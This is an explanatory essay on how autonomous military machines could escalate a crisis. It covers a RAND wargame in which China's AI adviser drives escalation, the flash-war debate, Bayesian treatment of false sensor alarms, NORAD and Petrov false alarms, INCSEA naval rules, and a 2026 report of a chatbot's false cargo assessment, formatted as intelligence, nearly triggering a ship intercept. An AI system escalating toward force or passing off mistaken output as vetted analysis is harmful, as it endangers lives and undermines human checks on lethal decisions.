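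A small change to the reaction model can reproduce this result. Suppose each person returns 1 newton plus half the force they felt. A push of 1 newton then gets 1.5 newtons in return, a gain of 1.5, while a push of 10 newtons gets 6, a gain of 0.6. Wherever the exchange starts, it moves towards 2 newtons and stays there. These numbers are illustrative, though Takagi and colleagues also fitted their data with a constant and a slope. For armed machines, a stable level is reassuring only if it is low, because two drones could settle into a steady exchange of either warning shots or missiles.

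Takagi and colleagues also tested 15 pairs of people seated face to face. Of these 30 people, 22 pushed back with much less force than they had felt, and the exchange faded. The researchers could not tell whether the other person's gaze, closeness or visible reaction was responsible. Whatever the cause, two machines would lack it unless somebody built an equivalent.

Designers can build a similar bias into a machine, even though it doesn't feel its own pushes. They know why their ship jams signals or turns on a radar, so they may rate these acts as milder than the other side's designers do. Suppose each program rates its own acts 10 per cent below the other side's rating of them. Each would then calculate that it was matching the other's last act, while the real intensity rose by 11 per cent with every response and about eightfold over 20 responses.

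### RAND's game with thinking machines

The best-known attempt to study such an encounter at the scale of a military crisis is a wargame in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. The lead author, Yuna Wong, said in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed.

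The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, published a step-by-step account of the game. China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from "Laoshi", China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched.

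Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side could not see the point of it. When the blockade failed, China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent submarine hunters, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died up to this point. Japan and the United States then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard.

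China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets near the islands, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond missile range and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued. Before the game, Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game.

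RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It also found that the risk depended on whether people or machines made the decisions, and which of them were at the front. Japan and the United States mostly let people decide and put machines at the front, so a mistake meant losing equipment. China relied on AI for many decisions while its crews were in the line of fire. RAND considered this the more dangerous combination, because machines can act before anyone intervenes and the resulting deaths create pressure to retaliate. The drawback of the Japanese and American approach was that it left China to decide when to escalate.

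Players also switched their machines to greater autonomy to signal resolve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. It also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although an ally may not see replacing crews with machines as a weaker commitment.

The sequence of moves doesn't look much like the fixed-ratio model. The Sasakawa account attributes much of the escalation to misunderstanding. The American side couldn't interpret the one-ship blockade, and China may have assumed that attacks on uncrewed targets carried little risk. The account offers less evidence that speed contributed, since Japan and the United States decided to sink the submarine after concluding that China's behaviour was unacceptable.

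RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. One game can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, such as a sunk cargo drone leading to a dead submarine crew, but it cannot show how likely that route is. Different players might have had China ignore the loss of its submarine. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that wargames, unlike real crises, give players a strong bias towards action. They propose running a game many times, changing one factor at a time and comparing the results with a baseline.

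### Could there be a "flash war"?

Several writers have combined the market crash and the military crisis into the idea of a flash war, which machines would start and widen before people could stop them. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, compares rival weapons to trading programs locked in a sell-off, and warns that a state may not be able to predict when its own system will fire first. Leys thinks testing would help only for a while, because both sides keep replacing their systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that automatic retaliation could turn an accident into a war. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that market crashes, unlike wars, only affect money.

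Sceptics reply that a fight started by machines becomes a war only if leaders choose it. History mostly supports them, including the recent example of Trump cancelling a strike on Iran in 2019. Leaders may also keep machines out of the most dangerous situations. Harvard's Belfer Center thinks the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, partly because of the risk of escalation.

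Leys worries about flash wars but also gives the sceptics some support. In one of his scenarios, an American combat drone rams a Chinese drone that has come too close to a piloted fighter. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more drones, but neither has a dead pilot to avenge. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". A government could also back down by blaming a malfunction, whether or not one had occurred.

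The most direct challenge comes from *Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It argues that nobody had tested claims about flash wars except through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and that better information from algorithms might calm a crisis. In early 2023 CSIS ran two crisis exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly split them into two groups and told only one how far the rival state had adopted AI. In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60 per cent of players in each group combined several kinds of response, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, instead of relying on force.

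This is useful evidence about how officials might react to news of a rival's AI, but it hardly tests the flash-war argument. With 29 players, only a large difference would have been detectable. CSIS had also scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did, which removed the feedback loop. And people made the decisions at human speed, whereas the argument is about what happens when events move too fast for people to decide.

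The reply to the sceptics is that leaders will still make the decisions, but machines may leave them with worse options and less time. Burgess Laird, who contributed to the wargame study, makes this case in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). A state that expects a sudden attack at machine speed has a reason to strike first, while its forces are intact. Once fighting starts, events may move faster than leaders can exchange messages or consider a way out. At sea, according to CNAS, a smaller navy might become the larger of the two within minutes by launching a surprise missile attack. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) applies this concern to nuclear weapons, because a government that fears losing a conventional war quickly may escalate sooner. It also acknowledges that autonomous systems could give leaders more time, for example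 by making military communications harder to disrupt.

Laird raises another problem, which the reaction model leaves out. A weapon programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull as a chance to attack. Its response would then get stronger as the other side's acts got weaker, so a low gain on the other side would no longer be enough to end the spiral.

On balance, the sceptics seem right about the isolated case. If Blue's ship and Red's aircraft shoot at each other in the strait, the most likely result is that one of them is destroyed and both governments are angry. The danger is greater if the exchange automatically draws in other forces, or if either government already believes that the side that fires second will lose its fleet.

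### Nobody can halt trading in the strait

The stock market's remedy, a pause when trading heats up, would be hard to copy for machines that meet outside a shared exchange. A trading halt works because every order for the futures passes through the exchange's computers, and traders accept the exchange's rules in order to trade there. The exchange can therefore stop everyone at the same moment. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices.

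No authority in the strait can stop both machines, and nobody can undo a missile hit. If Blue's ship pauses alone, Red's aircraft may keep going. To pause together, both machines would have to receive a signal they trust, but jamming has cut their radio links. Even a ceasefire between governments may not reach the machines. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States and China agree to a truce after two weeks of fighting, but the Americans cannot contact their autonomous submarines because the war has destroyed the satellites. One of the submarines sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the peace talks.

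A pause also does less for machines than for people. *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* describes experiments in which paired players chose how strong a blast to give each other, and closely matched each other's levels. A forced break reduced their negative emotion, and led to slightly milder blasts when that emotion was high. A program with a fixed gain will resume where it left off unless someone uses the pause to check the sensors, change its orders or call the other side. That call may go unanswered. CNAS reported in 2024 that China had often rebuffed American efforts to restore military communication links.

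## How should an agent treat a warning that may be false?

Suppose a sensor on Blue's ship warns that Red's aircraft is attacking. The sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless encounters. The chance that the warning is true also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all encounters that are attacks. If one encounter in 10,000 is an attack, a single warning has only about a 1 per cent chance of being true.

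A million encounters would include 100 attacks, of which the sensor would detect 99. The other 999,900 encounters would produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms would be real, so a fleet that fired at every alarm would hit about 100 harmless aircraft for each attacker.

A second sensor of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. An alarm is 99 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless encounter, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and rise to about 1 to 101 after one alarm, to roughly even after two and to 97 to 1 after three. Silence from a sensor divides the odds by 99, so if the first sensor gives an alarm and the second doesn't, the odds return to 1 to 9,999.

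Sensors on the same ship are rarely independent, because they may share a power supply, software or bad weather. The middle column of the next table assumes that one false alarm in ten has a cause that sets off every sensor at once.

| Sensors giving an alarm | Chance of attack if errors are independent | If a tenth of false alarms are shared | If all false alarms are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
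| 2 | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 3 | 99% | 9% | 1% |

Even a small shared fault removes most of the gain from adding sensors. In the middle column, the fault sets off all the sensors in one harmless encounter in 1,000, which is ten times as often as an attack happens. Adding more sensors with the same weakness therefore cannot raise the chance that a warning is true above about 9 per cent.

Nobody knows the base rate of attack in a disputed strait, and it changes. If a crisis raised it to one in 100, a single alarm would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack.

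### Missile attacks that never happened

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, falsely reported a Soviet attack. A technician had put a training tape into a computer, which somehow sent the data to the main warning centres, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* Investigators could never reproduce the failure. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, instead blames routine testing of an overworked computer system.

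*False Alarm*, a memo to President Carter, explains that the warning system automatically passed warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Several centres therefore received the same warning from a single computer. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alarm within minutes, but fighters had already taken off.

Three more false warnings followed within two weeks in 1980. The Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) traced all three to the same component in NORAD's computer system. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. The second lasted about 30 minutes on 3 June, and officers became suspicious because displays at different centres showed different numbers of missiles. The sensors had again detected nothing.

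Engineers then changed the program to recognise the error, but when a similar error occurred on 6 June, the program did not recognise it immediately. Some bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Congress's auditors at the GAO (1985) blamed a faulty chip and lax test procedures. The defence secretary told Carter to expect more false alerts but trusted "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

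The Soviet Union also relied on a human safeguard. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a warning centre near Moscow when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the reports. Petrov reported a false alarm, although he was not certain it was one. He distrusted the new system and thought the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles.

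In the table's terms, Petrov had one alarm repeated five times, because all the reports came from the same system. A program could have worked that out. His judgement about what a real first strike would look like is harder to automate, because a program would need a realistic model of an attack. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, so his decision did not by itself determine whether there was a war. If he had reported the attack as real, the decision would have passed to people with even less time.

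### A chatbot's mistake in an official format

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report falsely warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began preparing to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

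Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) reports that an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst also used AI to put the answer in the usual format for military intelligence, which apparently made it look like ordinary analysis. Aircraft were already in the air when officials re-examined the underlying intelligence and called off the intercept.

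CNN relied on four unnamed people, one of whom said that the episode "almost started a war". It could not find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senators have asked for investigations, but that their letter relies on public reports and does not independently establish the failures. We can only guess whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

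People made every decision to act in this case, so it was not an encounter between autonomous agents. But an agent that receives intelligence from other programs could make the same mistake. If a chatbot's answer reaches a ship's computer as both a cargo warning and an intelligence report, the computer may count one error as two warnings. So each warning needs a record of the original data it came from.

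A human reviewer may also fail to provide an independent check. Defense One (2026) described research from the Wharton business school that found people using language models rely on the model's judgement even when they know it is wrong. The officials who stopped the boarding avoided this problem by looking at the original intelligence.

### When does firing first pay?

To decide whether to fire, Blue's ship needs to consider both the probability of an attack and the harm that each possible mistake would cause. Let p be the probability that Red's aircraft is attacking. Let W be the harm from firing if the aircraft is not attacking, including any retaliation. Let D be the harm that firing first prevents if the attack is real.

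Firing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and waiting has an expected cost of p × D. Firing first pays when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, which means that

p > W / (W + D).

Suppose Blue measures all losses in drones, which is crude when lives are at stake, and sets W at 200. If firing first would save a crewed ship worth 600 drones, the threshold is 200/800, or 25 per cent. If it would save one drone, the threshold is 200/201, or 99.5 per cent. With independent sensors, two alarms would justify firing from the crewed ship, but the drone should hold fire even after three. An expendable machine can therefore wait where a crew could not, provided its owner is willing to lose it, though a rival may exploit the delay.

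D is often less than the full value of the ship. If the crewed ship can shoot down four missiles in five after launch, firing first saves only a fifth of 600, and the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent, so better defences make it safer to wait. But a drone that guards a crewed ship has to count the possible loss of the ship as well as its own.

The formula also leaves out the options between firing and doing nothing. The ship could turn away, launch decoys or take another reading. Another reading is worth taking as long as the ship can still defend itself afterwards.

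### The cost of waiting too long

Under the same formula, very weak evidence can be enough to justify firing. If Blue believes that Red's first strike would destroy a fleet worth 40,000 drones, and W is still 200, the threshold is about 0.5 per cent. One alarm would be enough, even though 99 in 100 such alarms are false. W would probably be much higher too, because firing could start a war between the fleets. But a government that fears losing everything may not wait for three sensors to agree.

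Waiting for all three sensors to agree also means missing more attacks. If each sensor detects 80 per cent of attacks and the sensors are independent, all three will detect the same attack only 51 per cent of the time, so a ship that required three alarms would fail to recognise almost half of attacks in time.

Two disasters in the Persian Gulf show both kinds of mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire, and the ship's automatic gun was on standby. Iraq called the attack a mistake. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first.

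Fourteen months later, the cruiser Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They also linked it to an identification signal from a military aircraft. US Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. The captain of a nearby American frigate had judged the aircraft harmless, but nobody stopped the launch.

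Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members, and an American Hornet on 2 April, killing the pilot. The system had misclassified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars and the Hornet as a ballistic missile. The Tornado's friend-or-foe signal was not working, and the battery that shot it down lacked the communications to see the wider air picture. People could have stopped both shots, but they had little time and had been trained to trust the system.

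The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed to the base rate. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the batteries had potentially millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, while Iraq fired only a handful of ballistic missiles. Even a tiny error rate could therefore kill friendly pilots. The cases also show that a rule letting a machine shoot only at incoming missiles is less safe than it looks, because the machine may mistake a piloted aircraft for a missile.

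### Estimating the risk of nuclear war by mistake

Researchers have studied false alarms most thoroughly in nuclear warning systems. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the steps between a warning and a launch, using NORAD's data on false alarms. They assumed that in a serious crisis both superpowers would adopt launch on warning, firing before the enemy's missiles land. Under that policy, they estimated that a lengthy crisis had about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. They did not estimate how often such crises would occur.

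In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) built a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch. They treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate, and ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values.

NORAD responded to warnings in three stages. An alert from one type of sensor led to a first conference, confirmation by a second type led to a threat assessment, and a high-confidence warning led to a conference with the president. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 first-stage conferences a year, but either zero or two threat assessments. Requiring a second type of sensor filtered out nearly all the errors. No false alarm is known to have reached the final stage in the United States.

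Requiring two sources to agree gives less protection against false alarms in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to a possible attack, one faulty sensor could be enough to reach that level. Trusting an alarm more in a crisis makes some sense, because an attack is more likely then, but it also means that everyone is readiest to believe an alarm when a mistaken response would do the most harm.

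The estimated chance that the United States or Russia would launch in response to a mistaken warning was about 2 per cent a year on average, with a median of 0.9 per cent and a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on guesses about how leaders would respond. Barrett and colleagues knew of no serious false alarm that had reached leaders during a crisis, so they treated every probability of a launch from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. For calmer periods they had one case, in 1995, when Russia mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile and did not retaliate. Their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three based on that case.

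The absence of a nuclear war does not establish how large the risk is. With a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 38 years without a launch in response to a false warning would be about 46 per cent. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* notes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Barrett and colleagues put more weight on ranges and trends than on specific values.

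Their result about time is more useful for designing machines. They assume that the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is

e^(−w/y),

where y is the average time needed. Their central value for y is 3.5 minutes. An American president would have about 20 minutes to decide after a warning of land-based missiles under launch on warning, and about three minutes if a submarine had fired from nearby. The alarm would remain unresolved in about 0.3 per cent of the first cases and 40 per cent of the second.

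Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, faced a short deadline after a false report that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. He told his superior that the report made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

Barrett and colleagues estimated that if both countries credibly moved their missile submarines farther from each other's coasts, the median yearly risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but people would have longer to recognise them. In the strait, if Blue's ship needs 30 seconds on average to check an alarm, about 4 per cent of alarms will remain unresolved after 100 seconds. If the ship first notices the aircraft when it is 20 seconds away, 51 per cent will remain unresolved when those 20 seconds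 are up.

### Can safeguards cause accidents?

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that adding safeguards can make a complex system more dangerous. Each safeguard is another part that can fail, and it may interact with the others in unexpected ways. In later work he added that backups can lead an organisation to take greater risks, and can make people less careful because each person expects someone else to catch a mistake.

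In one of Sagan's cases, from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. He sounded the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm and sent the pilots of nuclear-armed fighters to their aircraft. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

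The NORAD alarms of 1980 also fit the argument. The computer constantly sent test messages to show that its communication lines were working. These had the same format as real attack warnings, but with zeros for the number of missiles. When a chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with 2s, which turned routine test messages into attack warnings.

Other, more optimistic researchers believe that organisations with good training and enough backups can run dangerous systems very safely, and they can point out that none of these alarms led to a launch. The NORAD record supports part of each view, because a testing safeguard caused the 1980 alarms and separate sensors showed they were false. Before adding a safeguard to an armed machine, designers should therefore work out what the machine will do if that safeguard fails.

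Treating a lost signal as a sign of attack is a risky safeguard. In a crisis, NORAD counted unexplained sensor outages as evidence of an attack because saboteurs might have caused them. If Blue's ship and Red's aircraft both followed this rule, the jamming in the strait would trigger an alarm on both at the same moment. A third country could cause both alarms with one jammer.

### When one side's precaution becomes the other's alarm

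A state that receives a false alarm may raise the readiness of its forces while it checks. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group, warns that the other side can detect this and respond, and that its response then seems to confirm the original alarm. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested to Carter. The spiral in the reaction model can therefore begin without any hostile act.

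In Iraq on 24 March 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the friendly radar's signal for an enemy air defence system and fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt.

Blue's ship would be wrong to treat Red's reaction to it as an independent alarm. Suppose a faulty sensor has led Blue's program to put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent, and the ship turns on its targeting radar to check. Red's aircraft responds by locking its own radar onto the ship. If the program uses a 99 per cent chance that an attacker would do this and a 1 per cent chance that a harmless aircraft would, its estimate rises to about 50 per cent.

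But Blue's radar may have caused the reaction. If half of harmless aircraft lock on when a ship targets them first, the correct estimate is only about 2 per cent. Under the crewed ship's 25 per cent threshold, the first estimate would lead to a missile launch and the second would not. To estimate correctly, the program must account for its own actions and have a realistic figure for how often harmless aircraft lock on in response. Blue could estimate that figure from past encounters only if its crews and machines had recorded what they did before the aircraft reacted.

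## What did the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement require, and did it work?

American and Soviet crews faced much the same problem as Blue's ship. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, by the retired US Navy lawyer Pedrozo (2012), describes how both navies practised attacks on each other in the 1960s by aiming weapons or tracking ships with targeting radar. The targeted crew had to judge whether the next approach was practice too. In the 1972 agreement (INCSEA), the two governments promised to stop several of these acts.

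### How the two navies came to talk

In the 1950s the most dangerous encounters took place in the air, when American aircraft flew along or across the Soviet border to gather intelligence. By one account, the United States lost over 200 airmen in these encounters (Redden and Saunders 2012, *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*). Encounters at sea became more common in the 1960s, as the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that followed American fleets around the world.

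On 25 May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the American carrier Essex and crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its crew. Pedrozo writes that two weeks earlier Soviet warships had collided with the destroyer Walker as it kept them away from a carrier's flight operations in the Sea of Japan. But McKinney (2019), reviewing the historian David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, dates the Sea of Japan collisions to 1967, so Pedrozo may be off by a year. The Federation of American Scientists dates the American offer of talks to March 1968, so the bomber crash did not prompt it.

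The Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main reason it did. That year over 200 Soviet ships had taken part in an exercise called Okean, and a collision could easily have drawn in other ships nearby. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders worried about the maturity and ship-handling of their young captains. Soviet spy ships had also become common off American coasts, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ones near the Soviet Union. Relations between the two governments were also improving.

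Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, in Moscow in October 1971 and in Washington the following May. Smith, in *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes the speed to practical discussion away from political attention.

### What commanders had to do

The next table sets out the main rules, with a column for what they leave to judgement.

| Article | Rule | What someone still has to judge |
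|---|---|---|
| II | Obey the international rules of the road at sea | Which ship must give way |
| III | Stay well clear of the other side's ships | How close is too close |
| III | Don't hinder formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies | Whether a manoeuvre hinders them |
| III | When watching a ship, keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it | What counts as embarrassing |
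| III | Signal manoeuvres, and warn of submarines exercising nearby | Very little |
| III | Don't simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes; don't launch objects towards ships or light up their bridges | Very little |
| IV | Approach ships and aircraft with the greatest caution; no simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships or dropping of hazardous objects near them | How much caution is enough |
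| VI | Give three to five days' notice of actions that endanger ships or aircraft | Which actions are dangerous |
| VII | Report collisions and other incidents through the naval attachés in Washington and Moscow | Whether an encounter was an incident |
| IX | Meet every year to review how the agreement is working | Whose account is right |

The clearest rules ban acts that look like the start of an attack, such as pointing a missile launcher towards the other ship, but the list of weapons does not include targeting radars.

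The rules of the road in Article II are the regulations now called COLREGS. An earlier version was in force in 1972, and the present one took effect in 1977. When two powered ships are on crossing courses, the ship that has the other on its right must give way, and the second ship should hold its course and speed. Two ships meeting head-on both turn right, and an overtaking ship keeps clear of the one it is passing. Other rules cover lights, shapes and sound signals.

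Such rules work well between crews who want to avoid each other. *COLREG*, from the UN's shipping agency, IMO, reports 60 collisions in the Strait of Dover between 1956 and 1960. Twenty years later the total was only 16, after ships had begun to follow separate lanes in each direction. The rules work less well when a crew wants to get in the way. A carrier normally steams into the wind to launch aircraft, so a ship in its path can prevent the launch. INCSEA added the rules about formations and flight operations to address such obstruction.

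In May 1973, a protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to the other side's non-military ships. It did not address harassment of naval ships by civilian ships, which later became a problem off China.

### No fixed distances and no submarine rules

The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships or aircraft. Soviet negotiators wanted one, but the American delegation refused. Pedrozo approves of the refusal, arguing that a coastal state could use such distances to push surveillance away from its shores. As a compromise, the two sides created a committee to study the "practical workability" of fixed distances (provisions collected in Raynova, 2016, *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*). They never adopted any. The two captains, and later the two delegations, therefore had to agree between themselves on what "well clear" meant.

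Smith reports that the United States also insisted on leaving out encounters between submarines. American submarines secretly trailed Soviet ones, and it would have been hard for them to follow rules about distance and signals while staying hidden.

The agreement also applied only on the high seas, which excluded each country's territorial waters. It let both sides keep spying on each other, probably because neither would have signed otherwise.

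### Did incidents fall from 100 a year to 40?

Pedrozo gives the commonly quoted figure that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. The footnote cites a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral who wanted a similar agreement with China, not navy records. Pedrozo doesn't say who counted the incidents or how they defined one.

Other counts are hard to reconcile with the figure of 40 a year. According to a review, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's book lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 involving the United States and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. The book runs to 2016, so that is about seven a year, whereas 40 a year would have produced more than 1,700 incidents. Either incidents kept falling long after 1974 or the two counts measure different things.

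The count also depends on what crews report. In its *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* (2022), the U.S. Navy told commands that they were underreporting incidents with Russia, and that an encounter they had judged safe and professional could still be a violation. In the early years of the agreement, crews may have stopped reporting minor harassment once relations improved, which would make the fall in incidents look larger than it was. Or they may have reported more of it because their delegation needed examples for the annual review, which would make the fall look smaller.

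Incidents had also fallen before without a treaty. Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop from late 1968 through 1969, partly due to American statements of concern, and then a rise in 1970. The agreement followed that rise, so some of the later fall might have happened without it. Détente, the easing of US-Soviet tensions in the early 1970s, is another possible cause of the later fall.

But détente cannot explain why incidents apparently stayed down after it ended. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating INCSEA eight times around the Harlan County, a landing ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, but a legal adviser objected that the review was the place to complain about violations. The delegation went to Moscow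 in May, as Winkler recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. In 1985, after years of bad relations, the navy secretary, John Lehman, said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

The most convincing evidence that the agreement worked is that specific complaints changed how each side behaved. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped", and that American pilots had changed how they joined up with Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese recovery effort. The Americans protested through the agreement's channel, and the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said the harassment stopped.

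All of this testimony comes from Americans. McKinney criticises Winkler's history for using virtually no Russian sources, which leaves open whether Soviet officers thought their side was usually at fault. The Chinese historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement did not ease tension between the two countries but "merely changed the form of confrontation". That may be right, but the negotiators' aim was to have fewer collisions, even if the confrontation continued.

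### A semaphore message in October 1973

The agreement's first serious test came during the October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo, citing a 1998 article by Charles Meconis, writes that the ships had no serious incidents, "thanks in part to INCSEA".

RealClearHistory's *Yom Kippur War Nearly Brought U.S.-USSR to Blows* (2022) describes a much tenser encounter. Soviet ships shadowed the American fleet so aggressively that its commander, Admiral Daniel Murphy, sent a semaphore message asking his Soviet counterpart to respect the agreement's ban on pointing guns and missiles. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004), which draws on Russian memoirs and a Soviet staff officer's private journal, concludes that the Soviet squadron was on the verge of intervening and was much readier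 to fight than earlier studies had assumed.

Both accounts can be true if "serious" means a collision or a shot. Winkler's general finding, that incidents became fewer and milder after 1972, fits either account. But Murphy's message suggests that Soviet crews were breaking one of the clearest rules in 1973, so it would be wrong to cite that year as a case of two fleets simply obeying the agreement. Fear of a nuclear war could also have kept the fleets from shooting, with or without a treaty. INCSEA gave Murphy a specific, agreed rule to cite in his complaint, at a time when a vaguer warning might have sounded like a threat.

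### The Black Sea, 1988

On 12 February 1988, two Soviet frigates deliberately bumped the American warships Yorktown and Caron off the Crimean Peninsula. INCSEA was meant to end such contact but did not prevent this incident.

The American ships were in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as territorial, exercising innocent passage, the right to sail through another state's territorial sea without threatening it. The Soviet government held that foreign warships needed permission to do this, and the Americans had come to challenge that claim under a long-running programme. Aceves (1993) examines the programme's history in the Black Sea. INCSEA covered only the high seas, so in the Soviet government's view its captains could ram the ships without breaking the agreement.

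The agreement did help afterwards. At that summer's review, a Soviet admiral called the American operations unnecessarily provocative. Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989 the two governments declared that all warships have the right of innocent passage without giving notice or asking permission. McKinney describes an unwritten exchange in which the Soviet Union accepted the right and the United States no longer needed to demonstrate it so provocatively.

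### Why did the navies keep to it?

In 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called INCSEA "a quiet success for arms control". He attributed this to the two navies' shared interest in avoiding accidents, the simplicity of the rules, and the professional, low-key way officers dealt with complaints. Some of these conditions depend on human officers much more than others.

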